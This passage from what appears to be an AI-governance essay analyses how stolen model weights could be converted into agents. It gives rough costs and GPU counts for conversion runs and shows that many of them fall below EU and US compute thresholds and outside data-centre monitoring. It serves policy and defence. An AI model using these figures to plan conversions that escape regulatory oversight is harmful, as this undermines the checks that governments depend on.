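Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that applying the two highest security levels to algorithmic insights would change how an organisation works, with isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help, and they would be a heavy burden for a small non-profit developer. Weights are easier to protect than ideas because a developer can keep the weights on a few servers, while the ideas are in people's heads. A developer with limited means could therefore reasonably protect the weights more strictly than the training method.

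A stronger objection is that security only delays access to a model's capabilities, because open-weight models will catch up anyway. This is largely true for a general-purpose model, but a delay of six months or a year could give others time to prepare for what the model can do. A theft also cannot be undone, so a thief could keep the weights until conversion becomes cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If RL improved at that rate, the $6.4 million run would cost $800,000 two years after the theft. Nobody has shown that RL will improve that fast, and GPU rental prices could rise.

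Developers could also try to make stolen weights harder to use. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a system in which several parties each hold part of a model and the parts keep changing form, so that parts collected at different times do not fit together. In the paper's test, a Llama model reassembled from mismatched parts started with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Repairing it by further training took roughly 60% of the compute needed to train a model from scratch.

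For the assumed predictor, 60% would be about $95 million, and in RAND's scheme only a state with a top-priority programme could afford that repair. The protection depends on the pieces being incompatible, so it would not stop someone who copied a complete matching set. It also suits models that several parties run together, but most developers keep theirs in their own data centres.

### Training runs too small for a compute threshold

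Governments often decide which models to regulate by counting the operations used in training. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework used 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

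The assumed predictor exceeds the EU's threshold tenfold, but most ways of converting it would fall well short if counted alone.

| Conversion | Operations | Relative to the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | No training | – |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 demonstrations | 6 × 10^19 | about 1/170,000 |
| R1-Zero's attempts, repeated with the larger model | 1.1 × 10^23 | about 1/90 |
| RL at 1.6% of pretraining | 1.6 × 10^24 | about 1/6 |
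| RL at 10% of pretraining | 10^25 | equal |
| RL at 100% of pretraining | 10^26 | 10 times |

One remedy is to count all the compute used to train a model, including pretraining done by someone else. That would matter for an honest developer such as LawZero, which plans to fine-tune existing models and whose own training might otherwise stay below the threshold. It would not reveal a thief, who has no reason to report anything.

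Even for honest developers, the count is becoming less informative. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its law, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, and more of it generally produced a more capable model. Developers now also rely on synthetic data, reward models and imitation of stronger models, and regulators often leave out the compute behind these methods. The $100 fine-tuning run above is an extreme example, because the compute that produced its demonstrations would appear in another developer's count.

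Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that a limit of 10^26 FLOPs by itself could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, the company has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most. That threshold would still miss every conversion in the table that used less than 10% of pretraining compute. Lowering it to 10^23 would catch a run like R1-Zero's, but would also cover many harmless runs and still miss fine-tuning, which uses far less compute.

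Monitoring data centres has a similar weakness. Some proposals for international agreements would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. backslashN argues that Anthropic's figures undermine this assumption, because they suggest that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough. Conversion makes this worse, since a run using 1.6% of pretraining compute needs only about 600 GPUs for three months. The hardware is also widely spread, as the best-resourced developers together probably account for less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

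Compute thresholds can still be useful before a theft. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer study, and then using evaluations to decide which precautions to require. Used this way, a threshold could subject a large predictor to weight-security rules whether or not it had any goals. The obligation would fall on the developer, whom a regulator can identify, while the weights can still be protected.

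Regulation could also limit how well a model predicts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on RL and can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Such a limit would therefore apply to a predictor before anyone had turned it into an agent. Kaplan also sees drawbacks that other measures would have to offset. A further drawback is that the Scientist AI's loss might not be comparable with a language model's, because it would learn from relabelled text with a different objective.

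### Leaving a margin before release

Publishing a predictor's weights would give everyone the access that a theft gives one group. A developer considering publication should therefore plan for the most capable recipient, including one who spends millions of dollars on conversion and shares the result.

Tests of the predictor as released would miss improvements that others make later. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin below the level of capability known to be hazardous. They estimate that most of the enhancements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in pretraining compute, and many were worth more than a twentyfold one. As a rough guide to the buffer's size, a developer might treat a predictor trained with 10^26 operations as if it had taken between 5 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27.

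This is a crude allowance, because the gains were specific to particular tasks and the estimates leave out many agent scaffolds. A buffer wide enough for every possible improvement would keep useful scientific models from people who would never misuse them. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by fine-tuning their own model under secure conditions before release to see how capable a determined outsider could make it.

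Such tests need a generous budget for running the model as well as for training it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated cyberattack, "The Last Ones", that would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of the models the institute tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. At RAND's price, 30 million tokens cost about $150, so an evaluator who stopped sooner would have underestimated what even an amateur could afford.
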